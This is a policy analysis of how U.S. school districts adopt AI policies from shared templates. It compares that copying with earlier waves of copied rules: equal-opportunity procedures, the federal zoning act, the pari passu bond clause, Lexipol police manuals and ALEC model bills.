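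Centennial, a district north of Minneapolis, went from template to vote in about four months. Slides for its board describe a 13-page first draft that staff cut to "high-level policy", leaving out specific procedures. A working draft gave the superintendent or a designee the power to approve AI tools, while the association's template gave it to a committee. The board adopted the shortened policy on June 15. The slides list introducing the policy to staff, training them and refining the procedures as next steps, so any low awareness among teachers that week would have been because the district had not yet introduced the policy to them.

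These edits fit the evidence from trials in American cities, where new practices lasted best when they changed something staff already did. The districts that cut the most had existing procedures to use instead, and a district without such procedures would gain little by deleting the association's version.

### The firm behind the procedures manual

Quantum Bridge Solutions, the consultancy that volunteered to write the manual for Minnesota's model, is an example of an outside firm that can benefit from a template without selling it. The Minnesota School Boards Association scheduled a webinar for March 10 to walk districts through the model and the manual.

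Centennial's advisory group "partnered" with the firm for two working sessions that winter, and Centennial planned to base its procedures on the firm's draft. Centennial's slides credit the model policy itself to "MSBA/QBS", although the association credits the firm only with the manual. The firm therefore gained publicity across the state and a working relationship with at least one district. Neither the association's letter nor the slides name the firm's owners or mention a fee, so it would be unfair to assume that Centennial paid for the sessions.

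The incentive still matters because the firm would be an obvious candidate if a short-staffed district followed the suggestion in the Minnesota School Boards Association's model to have a vendor do some of the AI committee's work. The model also suggests regional cooperatives and free resources, so it doesn't push boards toward one supplier. The association could remove most of the doubt by publishing who drafted each part and asking contributors to disclose any school contracts.

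### Unions and other rival issuers

The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026) is a campaign toolkit from a union of 117,000 educators. It argues for keeping AI out of public education until people fully understand the risks, and it treats "AI literacy" as a Trojan horse. By contrast, the June 2025 sample policy of the National Education Association (NEA), the union's national parent, welcomed AI's potential. The two texts are 17 months apart, so the difference may reflect a change of mood among teachers as well as a disagreement within the union.

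The toolkit contains a sample district policy and three sample resolutions for school committees, as Massachusetts calls its school boards. One resolution would impose a moratorium on AI that students use directly, another would set rules for approving and using AI, and a third would do both. Most of the other samples are for bargaining: requests for information from the employer, a formal demand to negotiate, and separate contract language for groups such as teachers, support staff and college faculty.

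Contract language changes how a template spreads and how long it lasts. A school committee can repeal its own policy with a vote, but it generally can't drop a clause, good or bad, from a contract in force unless the union agrees. Researchers who compare only board policies would miss these rules. KJK lists teacher labor among the subjects Ohio's model omits, so a rival issuer is filling a gap present in every verbatim copy of the state's text.

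AI moratoriums may be spreading without a template. Racket's *Is There Momentum to Ban AI, Screens Inside Minnesota Schools?* (2026) reported in October that the largest districts in New York and California had just enacted AI moratoriums and screen restrictions for younger students, and that parent groups in Minnesota wanted the same. Theories of imitation predict that parents will cite the country's biggest districts, though the Minnesota parents may simply share those districts' worries.

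New authors and organizations keep issuing templates. On November 30, 2026, *New sample policy aims to shape rules for AI use in schools* (Wintersmith and Rath) covered a sample policy that the Parabola Center, a policy nonprofit, meant to help school communities vet AI products. Minnesota school boards could also use the independent template in Moberg's *Introduction to AI Policy Template for Minnesota K-12 School Districts*, which draws on policies from states and districts around the country.

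More templates reduce monoculture only if boards use them. Suppose three issuers serve 80%, 10% and 10% of the districts in a hypothetical state. The chance that two random districts have the same text is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 66%. If each issuer served a third of the districts, the chance would be 33%. A fourth template that nobody adopts would change neither figure. State associations with subscription services start with a large advantage, and a union toolkit posted online may do little to reduce it.

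Rival templates can also be more alike than their politics suggest. Moms for Liberty's sample policy lists preserving "the central role of teachers in instruction" among its purposes, which is close to the Massachusetts union's main argument. Moberg's template was compiled from existing policies and could repeat their omissions. Competition among templates is most useful on issues where the issuers have different interests, such as labor rules or parental consent, and least useful for problems that none of them has thought of.

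### Copied errors and chatbot drafting

The best-documented copied flaw in school AI texts is the outdated ChatGPT footnote that Utah took from TeachAI. On the same page, the Utah State Board of Education's *AI Framework* (2026) links to TeachAI's website for a fuller list of definitions. Readers who follow the link will see whatever TeachAI publishes next, good or bad, but the footnote will stay outdated until someone in Utah edits it.

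None of the documents from Ohio, Montana or Minnesota connects a copied clause to a wrongly punished student or a leaked record, and none reports a fabricated citation in a district's AI policy. This is weak evidence that copying is harmless, because such harm would be hard to trace. A family that loses a dispute over an AI detector sees one district's policy and has no reason to learn that 200 others contain the same sentence. The district's lawyer might know, but has good reasons to settle quietly.

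Some officials openly use chatbots for work of this kind. NHAIEC's *New Hampshire PreK-12 Generative AI Framework*, written by a group that includes the state's school boards association, acknowledges "insights and organizational support" from generative AI but describes the text as mainly human work. Gorton and Salmela credited Google's Gemini for a list of everyday technologies on one of their slides. In Stevensville, Konen has used AI to draft a shared vision for the athletics committee and then job descriptions for coaches, but does not describe using it for the AI policy.

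These disclosures are honest but too general to help trace an error. If the New Hampshire framework misstated the law, a reader couldn't tell from its acknowledgment whether the mistake came from a chatbot or a committee member. Saving the prompts and early drafts would settle the question and take almost no effort.

### Districts that leave a paper trail

At least four of the six Minnesota districts did much more than fill in blanks, so boards don't always copy templates unread. But these cases are very weak evidence of how often boards edit, because districts that edit are easier to find. Their staff produce slides and marked-up drafts when they compare the model with their own procedures, while a board that approves the model in a packet of twenty policies leaves only one line in the minutes.

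The documents also cover each template only from its issuer to the board's vote and, in Centennial, to a list of next steps. They contain no accounts from teachers of which rule changed a lesson, or from students of asking for permission under policy 625. Nor can this evidence show whether Ohio's deadline affected what happened in schools, because Ohio and Montana differ in their templates, the size of their districts and much else.

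Researchers could improve on the case reports with a small study of 50 Minnesota districts picked at random. They would collect whatever each district has filed as policy 625 and measure how much of the association's text remains. This would show, to within about 14 percentage points, what share of boards copied the text nearly unchanged. The researchers could then interview teachers, whom the case reports leave out, in five districts that changed nothing and five that changed a lot.

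## Earlier waves of copied rules and their long-run results

Employers, state legislatures, bond lawyers and police departments have all adopted shared texts on a large scale, and researchers have followed some of the results for decades. This section looks at those older rules because no American school or city has had an AI policy long enough to show what copying one does over twenty years.

The five cases here are a skewed sample because scholars and reporters write about copied rules that caused trouble, and few people study those that worked. The cases are therefore better evidence of how long a flaw lasts once it has spread than of how often copied rules have serious flaws.

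### Equal-opportunity procedures at work

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned job discrimination but did not tell employers what procedures would satisfy the law. No single body issued a standard set, and employers copied grievance procedures, antidiscrimination policies and equal-opportunity offices from one another, partly to show good faith and partly to calm employees who might sue. Federal contractors faced a more detailed order, which from 1971 required them to write affirmative action plans with annual goals and put a staff member in charge.

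The shared procedures gave employees somewhere to complain and gave employers a cheap way to show that they took the law seriously. Over time, judges began to accept them as evidence of compliance. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that grievance procedures and antiharassment policies became symbols of compliance within organizations before judges adopted the idea.

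Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, measured how this affected the people who sued. They analyzed 989 federal opinions issued between 1967 and 1999 and recorded when a judge "deferred" to a procedure, meaning the judge treated its mere existence as evidence against discrimination. They did not count it as deference if the judge examined the procedure's quality even briefly.

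A 1986 case against Mississippi Power & Light shows what a judge can find by examining an employer's policy rather than deferring to its existence. The company said it had denied a woman a promotion under its antinepotism policy because her husband also worked there. The court ruled for her. It found that the company had often ignored the policy when men with wives on the payroll applied for jobs, and had not mentioned it to her until she filed her complaint. Her promotion would not have broken the policy anyway.

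Deference became more common as the procedures spread. It appeared in 20% to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

For each procedure that a judge deferred to without examining it, the employee's odds of winning at least a partial victory were about two-thirds lower. An employee's even chance would fall to about 25%. If the judge examined the procedure and found it adequate, that chance would fall to about 23%, so an unexamined policy helped the employer almost as much as a good one. The drop was steeper before liberal judges, who otherwise ruled for employees somewhat more often.

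These figures don't prove that deference decided the cases, because a judge may skip the scrutiny when the employee's claim is weak for other reasons. Krieger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared opinions by the same judge, which rules out fixed differences between judges as the explanation, but not differences between cases. They also found an equally large effect in 450 rulings where the law barred judges from drawing inferences against the employee, which makes it harder to argue that judges used the procedures to justify decisions they had already made.

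In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, published 35 years after the order to contractors, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) presented what they called the first systematic analysis of whether the procedures changed who got promoted. They combined a survey of 708 private workplaces with employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their staff from 1971 to 2002. They compared each workplace before and after it adopted a practice, allowing for changes in its size, its labor market and the economy.

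The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. For diversity committees, a 19% increase in the odds for white women meant their share of managers rose from 23% to about 26%.

| Practice | Workplaces using it in 2002 | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Affirmative action plan | 63% | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity training | 39% | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
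| Diversity committee | 19% | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Diversity ratings for managers | 19% | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking programs | 19% | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 11% | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Mentoring programs | 11% | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

Diversity training was the most popular practice the government did not require, and it was among the least effective. Committees, which half as many employers used, were the most effective. Employers were evidently not copying the practices that worked, and for most of the period they had no way to know which ones did.

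Kalev and colleagues concluded that practices work better when someone is responsible for the result. Training, for example, did more for white women in workplaces that also had a plan, a committee or dedicated staff. Outside inspection helped too. After a federal compliance review, the odds rose by about 8% for both white women and black men, while winning a federal contract brought no gains in itself. Employers chose their own practices, so a new commitment to diversity may have led both to a practice, such as a committee, and to some of the gains. The results held up in several tests for this, including one that dropped every workplace that never adopted the practice.

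This is the most encouraging evidence in any of the five cases for templates like Missouri's EHBD, which puts one AI coordinator in charge. EHBD's training requirement looks less promising on its own. The comparison is loose, because teaching staff which chatbot to use is much simpler than changing how managers judge people. The result on inspections is a warning for Ohio, where boards had to adopt an AI policy but don't have to send it to anyone.

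The court rulings suggest that if nearly every district has an AI policy, a judge might take having one as a sign that a district protects student data, whether or not anybody follows it. Better drafting can't remove this risk, and although an issuer can quickly correct its template, it can't undo legal precedent. In the employment cases, judges' deference was still rising when the data ended, 35 years after the Civil Rights Act.

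### The federal zoning model

The clearest case of a government template is the zoning law that the US Department of Commerce wrote for the states in the 1920s. Zoning divides a city into districts and limits what owners can build in each. Cities needed their state's permission to zone, so the department drafted a statute that a legislature could pass to grant it. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, appointed the drafting committee in 1921. The committee included a lawyer from New York's zoning committee, a former president of the national real estate association and people from the US Chamber of Commerce, according to the department's *A Standard State Zoning Enabling Act* (1924).

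The text spread quickly. In a foreword, Hoover wrote that 11 states had passed acts modeled "wholly or partly" on it within a year, and that legislators had introduced similar bills in four more. The Department of Commerce was promoting its own work, and "partly" could cover a lot of local rewriting. Even so, few AI templates have such precise records of who adopted them.

States mainly gained legal safety. Mises Wire, a libertarian site critical of zoning, reports that the department sent its two model planning acts to every state legislature, partly to win the courts' approval when zoning's constitutionality was in serious doubt. A text from a prestigious federal committee was easier to defend than one a city had written itself. In 1926 the Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty*.

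The model also made zoning hard to loosen. Under its section on changes, if the owners of 20% of the affected or neighboring land protested an amendment, the city council needed a three-quarters vote to pass it. This protected owners from sudden changes next door, but it also let a fairly small group of neighbors block new housing that most of the council wanted.

A century later, many American communities have too few homes and high housing costs. Blumenthal's *It's Not Only Hoover's Fault* considers the act's centennial alongside that shortage, in an issue of the housing department's research journal devoted to 100 years of federal-model zoning. As the title suggests, the template is not to blame for everything. The act let cities zone but contained no instruction to require large lots or ban apartments. Local councils chose those rules, and some might have found another legal route to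 them without Hoover's text.

Fixing the copied laws has been slow and is still incomplete. According to the American Planning Association's *Standard State Zoning Enabling Act and Standard City Planning Enabling Act*, the two federal models still supply the institutional structure in many states, although some details may have changed. The department revised its text in 1926, two years after the first printed edition. But a state that had already passed an earlier version needed a new statute to get the changes, and each of its cities had its own ordinance and map under that statute.

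Families buy houses expecting zoning to protect them, so the longer a zoning rule stays in place, the more people would lose if it changed. AI policies create few such financial stakes. A district can repeal a ban on chatbots without lowering anyone's wealth. The exceptions are rules that other commitments depend on, such as a five-year contract with the one approved vendor or a clause in a union agreement.

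As in the zoning case, states and school districts have two layers of text. Utah's model AI policy will apply by default to districts that miss the deadline, which could give the state's drafters the kind of influence Hoover's committee had. A flaw in Utah's model would be much easier to fix, as long as the state updates the default and districts have not copied the old wording into their own manuals.

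### A bond clause that lawyers could not explain

When a government borrows abroad, its bond contract usually contains a *pari passu* clause (Latin for "on equal footing"). *Restructuring sovereign debt after NML v Argentina* (2017) describes it as a boilerplate promise to rank the debt equally with the borrower's other debts. It is unclear what this adds for a country, which can't be liquidated and divided among its creditors like a bankrupt company.

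Gulati and Scott learned from more than 200 interviews for *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* that lawyers copied the clause from one deal to the next. No association or company had issued it. Copying kept contracts familiar to investors, the benefit that Kahan and Klausner's theory predicts, and let lawyers close deals quickly. But many of the lawyers did not know why the clause was there. Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati report in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu* that lawyers often explain terms no one understands by telling stories about the terms' origins.

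The investment fund Elliott Associates used the clause to collect on defaulted Peruvian debt, after refusing Peru's offer to exchange the debt for new bonds. Nobody had yet settled what the clause meant for a country's debts, according to Flandreau's history of it. Elliott argued that it allowed a court to interfere with Peru's payments to other creditors. The strategy worked in September 2000, when Peru was about to make a large payment on its newer bonds, and Elliott got its money.

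Suppose a country owes $10 million in interest to creditors who accepted new bonds and $100 million in overdue debt to creditors who refused. If the clause only concerns legal rank, the country can pay the $10 million and keep negotiating with the others. On Elliott's reading, the country can't pay the first group in full unless it also pays the second. A creditor who refuses every compromise can then hold up payments to everyone who accepted one.

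Lawyers now had a clear warning, and Argentina's creditors soon tried the same argument. By January 2004, New York's main banks were telling a court that the argument was wrong, yet new bonds kept using the equal-treatment clause. On October 26, 2012, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Argentina had broken the clause in its bonds. In *Second Circuit Adheres Strictly to the Rules of Contract*, Keenan describes the ruling as a measured application of ordinary contract law. Argentina eventually paid some of the holdouts large sums.

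In August 2014, almost 14 years after Elliott's victory over Peru, the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a corrected standard clause stating that equal rank does not require equal payment. The new wording applied only to new bonds, and a bond can last for decades. Just Money's *Sovereign Debt Architecture, Suspended* (2022) noted that most sovereign bonds still include some form of an equal-rank clause, which it called "bizarre".

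Lawyers may have had good reason to leave the clause alone after 2000. A country that deleted it might have made investors wonder what it was planning and seemed to admit that Elliott had read its older bonds correctly. No country wanted to be first. A trade body could act for all of them at once, but none did until 2014. This is a good argument for having one organization issue the shared text, since Neola or a school boards association can act for all its members in the same way.

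The case is also a poor match for AI policies because few people could profit much from a badly worded chatbot rule. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) is about flawed terms that one side can use as leverage in a later dispute. An AI policy can contain minor flaws of this kind, such as the contradictory scope clause in Zywave's template. But investors have no market for buying up such disputes, so a flaw may remain in hundreds of manuals without anyone testing it.

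Old bonds are also much harder to change than old policies, since the borrower needs its creditors' consent. The closest parallel is the lawyers' behavior. They knew about a problem for years but kept copying the usual text because each of them could defend it more easily than a new one.

### Police manuals by subscription

Lexipol, a private company founded in 2003, is the closest match to the firms that sell AI policies to schools. It writes manuals for police departments and sends out updates and training. Eagly and Schwartz (2018) used public records requests to show, in *Lexipol: The Privatization of Police Policymaking*, that more than 3,000 public safety agencies in 35 states had contracts with the company. Its policies covered subjects such as deadly force, racial profiling and immigration enforcement.

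Estimates of Lexipol's reach have grown since. Eagly and Schwartz (2022), in *Lexipol's Fight Against Police Reform*, put it at more than a fifth of American law enforcement agencies. *Lexipol LLC*, a profile by the Quaker advocacy group AFSC, reports growth from 40 California agencies in 2003 to some 8,000 agencies. That would be over two-fifths of the country's roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies, but the figure probably includes fire departments and other public safety agencies.

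California comes close to a monoculture. AFSC cites the company's 2012 claim that it served 95% of the state's police agencies, and a 2018 survey in which 166 of the 200 largest law enforcement agencies (83%) used its policies. A routine update from a company with this reach could put the same AI rules into thousands of police manuals.

A small police department gains a lot from such a service. It may have a dozen officers and no lawyer, and court decisions keep changing the law on searches and the use of force. A subscription gives the chief professionally written policies and someone to revise them.

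The most serious criticism concerns rules on force. New York City has barred its officers from shooting into vehicles since 1972, and many other departments have similar bans. The Appeal reports that Lexipol has argued against such bans. Bruce Praet of Lexipol told the outlet that departments "should not become more restrictive" than the Supreme Court's standard, which officers have learned to work under. Schwartz replied that the company had given more weight to the risk of lawsuits than to what a wide range of experts consider good policy for reducing police killings.

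Praet's position has some logic. If a manual is stricter than the Constitution, an officer can act lawfully and still break department rules, and the family of someone the officer shot may use that in court. But the manual is meant to guide officers as well as to defend the city. A department whose rules require no more than the law does gives up the chance to prevent shootings that are legal but unnecessary. Eagly and Schwartz argue that limits on the use of force are a long-recognized way to reduce police killings, and that Lexipol has become one of the most powerful opponents of tightening them.

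This flaw, if it is one, has lasted for a different reason from the bond clause. The issuer could change thousands of manuals in its next update, but central updating helps only with problems the issuer wants to fix, and this issuer believes its text is right. It also sells to police departments, which pay for lawsuits, and not to the people officers shoot at.

AI policy has the same gap between customers and the people affected. School boards and employers choose the template, not the students accused of cheating or the applicants whom software rejects. Oklahoma's model AI policy tries to protect the district from liability, while Ohio's has no rule on software that claims to detect AI writing. An issuer could sell both policies for years without hearing from a student. However, mistakes with AI in schools are seldom as serious as a police shooting, and a family can attend a board meeting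 more easily than a crime suspect can lobby a police chief.

A mandate can increase demand for ready-made text, as New York's experience shows. In 2020, Governor Andrew Cuomo ordered local governments to work out police reforms with residents, elected officials and the police, then certify to the state that all of them had contributed. The Intercept (2020) reported that the mayor of Saranac Lake believed a number of towns were considering contracts with Lexipol because of recent legislation. An order meant to produce local rules could send towns to a national supplier. New York's certification requirement was stricter than anything in Ohio's AI law, but a town could probably have met it by holding a meeting about a finished manual.

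### Model bills for busy legislators

Of the groups in these cases, state legislators copy on the largest scale. The Center for Public Integrity's *You elected them to write new laws* (2019) was part of "Copy, Paste, Legislate", a joint investigation with USA Today and The Arizona Republic. The team used software to compare nearly a million bills with known model bills from companies, industry groups and think tanks. Gannett, which owns the two newspapers, said the work took two years and more than 30 reporters.

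They found at least 10,000 bills that legislators had copied almost entirely from model bills over eight years. These were only about 1% of the bills examined, but more than 2,100 became law, an average of more than 260 a year. Pham and colleagues found a similar share, 1.4%, for AI bills, using a different method and only three model bills.

The best-known issuer of model bills is ALEC, the conservative group whose AI bill had few close copies. Democracy Forward (2025), a liberal legal group that opposes ALEC, cites a count of 2,900 bills based on ALEC's models between 2010 and 2018, of which more than 600 (about 21%) became law. That rate matches the investigation's overall figure, but both may well come from the same data. In an earlier, much smaller count in Nonprofit Quarterly, 12 of 132 ALEC bills (9%) became law.

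Gannett promoted the investigation as the first to reveal the extent of the copying. Farrell (2019) pointed out in *The Lavatories of Democracy* that the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez had already studied the question. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Hertel-Fernandez argued that legislators use business groups' bills when they lack the time and staff to write their own and already sympathize with business.

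His evidence included the ALEC bills that states enacted in 1995. In a 2014 article for the London School of Economics, he wrote that states were much more likely to enact these bills if they spent less on their legislatures, if their legislators spent less time on policy, or if their legislators were more conservative. He acknowledged that one year of data can't account for every other difference between states.

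Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, found a similar pattern in ordinary copying between states. They measured how similar the text was in laws on 12 subjects that spread across the country between 1982 and 2014. Less professional legislatures copied more text from earlier adopters, most likely because they lacked money for staff. This supports the worry about small adopters of AI templates more directly than Shipan and Volden's study of smoking rules does, which did not look at wording.

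Model bills can lead legislators to learn less from other states' experience. Jansa and Kristin Garrett compared state laws on two issues with each other and with interest groups' model bills. In an article for LSE (2015), they reported that legislators tended to start from the groups' texts instead of other states' experiments. If school boards behave the same way, a district that finds a better way to run AI training may have little influence on other districts unless an issuer notices and adds it to the next template.

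Direct evidence on whether copied laws work worse is scarce. Jansa examined organ donor registrations and told Route Fifty (*The Problem With Copycat Legislation*, 2022) that copying was associated with "about a 12% reduction in success". If a law written for local conditions would bring in 10,000 new donors, a heavily copied one might bring in about 8,800. Jansa added that having the policy gets a state "most of the way there". A state that would otherwise pass no law is therefore better off copying one.

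The 12% gap may overstate the harm of copying. States that copy more tend to have less money for staff, and they may also spend less on telling drivers how to register, which would lower registrations whatever the law's wording. AI policies also may not show a gap this large. An organ donor law needs to fit a state's licensing offices and records, while a rule against pasting student files into a chatbot works much the same everywhere. The parts of an AI policy that name committees and set review dates are more like the donor law, because they need to fit the organization.

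Laws copied from flawed model bills can take years to repeal, and some are never repealed. After the killing of Trayvon Martin in 2012 drew attention to "stand your ground" self-defense laws, which ALEC had promoted, activists pressured the companies that supported the group. An issuer can withdraw a model within days of a scandal, but the statutes stay in force until each legislature repeals them. By the time a legislature considers repeal, some people disagree about whether the law is flawed. The same would be true of Workday's definition of a "controlling factor" if more states had passed it.

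### Easy to revise and quick to go out of date

AI policies have a real advantage over most of these texts, because the people who adopted one can usually change it on their own.

| Text | What it takes to change a copy already in force | Who may want to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity procedures | A decision by the employer, but new rulings to change what courts accept | Employers who win cases with them |
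| Zoning acts | A new state law, then new city ordinances | Owners who benefit from limits on building |
| Bond clause | Consent from creditors, or a wait until the bond is repaid | Creditors who refuse to settle |
| Police manuals | Approval of an update or a local edit | Departments worried about lawsuits |
| Model bills | A vote of the legislature | The groups that promoted them |
| AI policies | A board vote or an executive's signature | Mostly nobody, unless a vendor or union contract depends on them |

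This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the subject of an AI policy changes much faster than bonds or buildings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new products make part of an AI policy obsolete every 18 months, and that a correction takes ten months to go from the issuer to board approval, as MSBA's first AI texts did in Smithville. The policy would be out of date for ten of every 18 months, or 56% of the time. A zoning rule that goes out of date every 30 years and takes ten years to fix would be out of date a third of the time. To match that, the school board would have to adopt each correction within six months.

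Boards can shorten the delay by keeping fast-changing details out of the policy, as Missouri's template does and as Burnsville's staff proposed. Zoning and bonds had no such arrangement because owners and investors relied on the details.

Because AI products change quickly, researchers also have less time to find out which policies work. Kalev and colleagues needed about three decades of records to tell which diversity practices worked, but an AI policy from 2024 will be of little practical interest in 2054. Researchers would have to compare districts within a year or two of adoption, while the products the policy covers are still in use. To do that, they would need records that few districts keep, such as the date of each revision and the number of incidents before and after it.

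Finding copied rules also takes continued monitoring. The 2019 investigators could compare a million bills because legislatures publish them and several newsrooms paid for the work. One of those newsrooms, the Center for Public Integrity, closed in 2025 and dissolved in July 2026. School AI policies would be harder to track because they are scattered across thousands of websites, and fewer newspapers can afford to try.
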